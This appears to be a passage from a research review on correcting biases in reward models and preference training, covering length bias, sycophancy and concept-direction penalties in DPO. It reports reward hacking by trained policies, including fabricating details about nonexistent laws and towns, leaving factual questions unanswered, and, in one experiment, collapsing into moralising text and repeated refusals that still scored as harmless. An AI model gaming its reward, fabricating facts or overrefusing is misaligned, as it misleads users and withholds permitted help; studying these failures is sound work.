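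A second theorem, the positive counterpart, shows that measuring true quality and the other spurious features in both trained policies' answers is always enough to classify the outcome correctly. This is nearly true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in those quantities. The hard part is measuring true quality and listing the features that might shift. A correction that passes has been shown to cause no substitution among the listed features, but it could still cause substitution involving features that were not listed.

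A practical test is to use best-of-N sampling or a short training run from at least two starting policies, and to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with partial corrections when quality falls. If a weaker correction improves the policy, the full one was too strong, and if none does, the correction probably removed something useful. Testing several strengths this way would be a good first test for HARVE, whose edits all go beyond full removal and which its developers haven't yet used in training.

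Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to show success by this standard. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of those, calibration and nulling, comes from the new tests. Another twelve found that the resulting policy improved but didn't track a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the policy improved. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. The standard is demanding, and a method that doesn't meet it may still work.

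### How much undeserved reward runs through length

Even a perfect length correction can remove only the part of a policy's undeserved reward that comes from length. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of that part in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. With no correction applied, they trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small reward models from the same two families, then scored the answers with a "gold" reward that stood in for true quality. They counted any gain in the training reward that the gold reward didn't match as undeserved.

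The table gives their results in percent. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Policy | Reward model | Undeserved share of the gain | Part of that linked to length | Length's share of the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41 | 22 | 9 |
| Qwen | Llama | 43 | 30 | 13 |
| Llama | Qwen | 61 | 14 | 9 |
| Llama | Llama | 66 | 22 | 15 |

Length's share of the undeserved reward was estimated by comparing answers that policies from different random seeds gave to the same prompt at the same point in training. The share is the slope of undeserved reward on log length, multiplied by the growth in log length over training. This estimate is correlational and overlaps with the share for formatting, which accounts for 35 percent of the undeserved reward when both models are Qwen and at most 4 percent under the Llama reward model.

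The gold reward, which averages Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, is also biased. Both models penalised long maths solutions and hedged answers in Fein and colleagues' tests. If they underrate long answers in general, some of the reward that looks undeserved was in fact deserved. Judges from an unrelated model family agreed with the gold reward on 85 to 86 percent of pairs, which limits the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

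If the estimates are taken at face value, a correction that removed exactly the length part would leave 70 to 86 percent of the undeserved reward, which a policy could pursue in different ways depending on the reward model. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about nonexistent laws, studies and towns. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details 97 to 100 percent of the time. Those trained against the Llama reward model did so 17 to 30 percent of the time, but they left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead.

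Sycophancy followed a different pattern. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion had gold rewards 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than answers that didn't, but got about the same training reward. Training didn't make the policies more sycophantic, presumably because agreeing didn't increase their reward. Nulling an agreement direction would do little for such a reward model, which would instead need to reward correctness more.

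Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the training reward with the gold reward on a random sample of answers, with a penalty for large undeserved rewards. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20 percent of answers instead of 2 percent raised the policy's win rate by about 4 points. These checks use the policy's current answers, so they avoid the gap between audit and training. However, they require a better source of scores than the reward model used in training.

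### Choosing a direction for use in training

A concept direction can also shape what a model learns from preference pairs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO in effect treats β log(π/π₀) as an answer's reward, so the policy's own preference margin replaces the difference between two reward-model scores.

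For a margin s, an activation z and a direction v of length 1, they added a penalty proportional to the average of

[(∇s·v)(z·v)]².

The first factor measures how strongly the margin responds to movement along v, and the second measures how far the activation lies along v. For a linear score, ∇s is w, and the penalty is proportional to (w·v)². Like nulling, the penalty reduces the score's dependence on v, but it does so gradually, while the rest of the network can adjust.

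During DPO, OLMo 3 7B becomes more likely to abandon an answer when a user challenges it. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. Models with 13 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. The benchmarks test capability, so they might not reveal other changes, such as a shift towards more confident wording.

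Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, much as Papadatos and Freedman did, worked no better than lowering the learning rate. A language model judged fewer than 1 percent of the training pairs to contain a sycophantic answer, and more of those answers were rejected than preferred. A penalty on individual answers can correct little in such data.

Fel and colleagues compared three sycophancy directions before choosing one, mainly by steering with them. The best was a difference of means between replies that gave in with an apology and replies that stood firm. Steering along it moved the rate of giving in between 0 and 90 percent, while a random direction lowered it only to 43 percent. The closest they came to comparing directions in training was data filtering, where removing 30,000 pairs picked out by this direction reduced sycophancy slightly more than using a direction from earlier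 researchers did. They didn't repeat the penalty experiment with each direction, so how much the choice matters for sycophancy is still unknown.

They did make that comparison on images. In their training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They penalised reliance on a background direction and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst. Accuracy was about 90 percent with a difference of means, about 80 percent with a logistic regression probe, and 61 to 63 percent with directions chosen purely to separate the two backgrounds as well as possible. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's account of why the two kinds of direction differ.

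A direction can also stop matching its concept as the network changes during training. When the whole image network was trained with the direction fixed, it began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised worst-case accuracy from about 85 to 95 percent. For sycophancy, both the fixed and the recomputed direction worked.

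The concepts in a reward model can't shift in this way if it is frozen during policy training, but the policy can still change its answers. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a reward computed entirely from a harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of the model. The harmfulness of its answers to jailbreak prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also answered fewer safe prompts. The share fell from 98 to 80 percent on the prompts used to choose a checkpoint, where 80 percent was the minimum allowed, and from 91 to 67 percent on safe prompts not used for that choice. With longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless.
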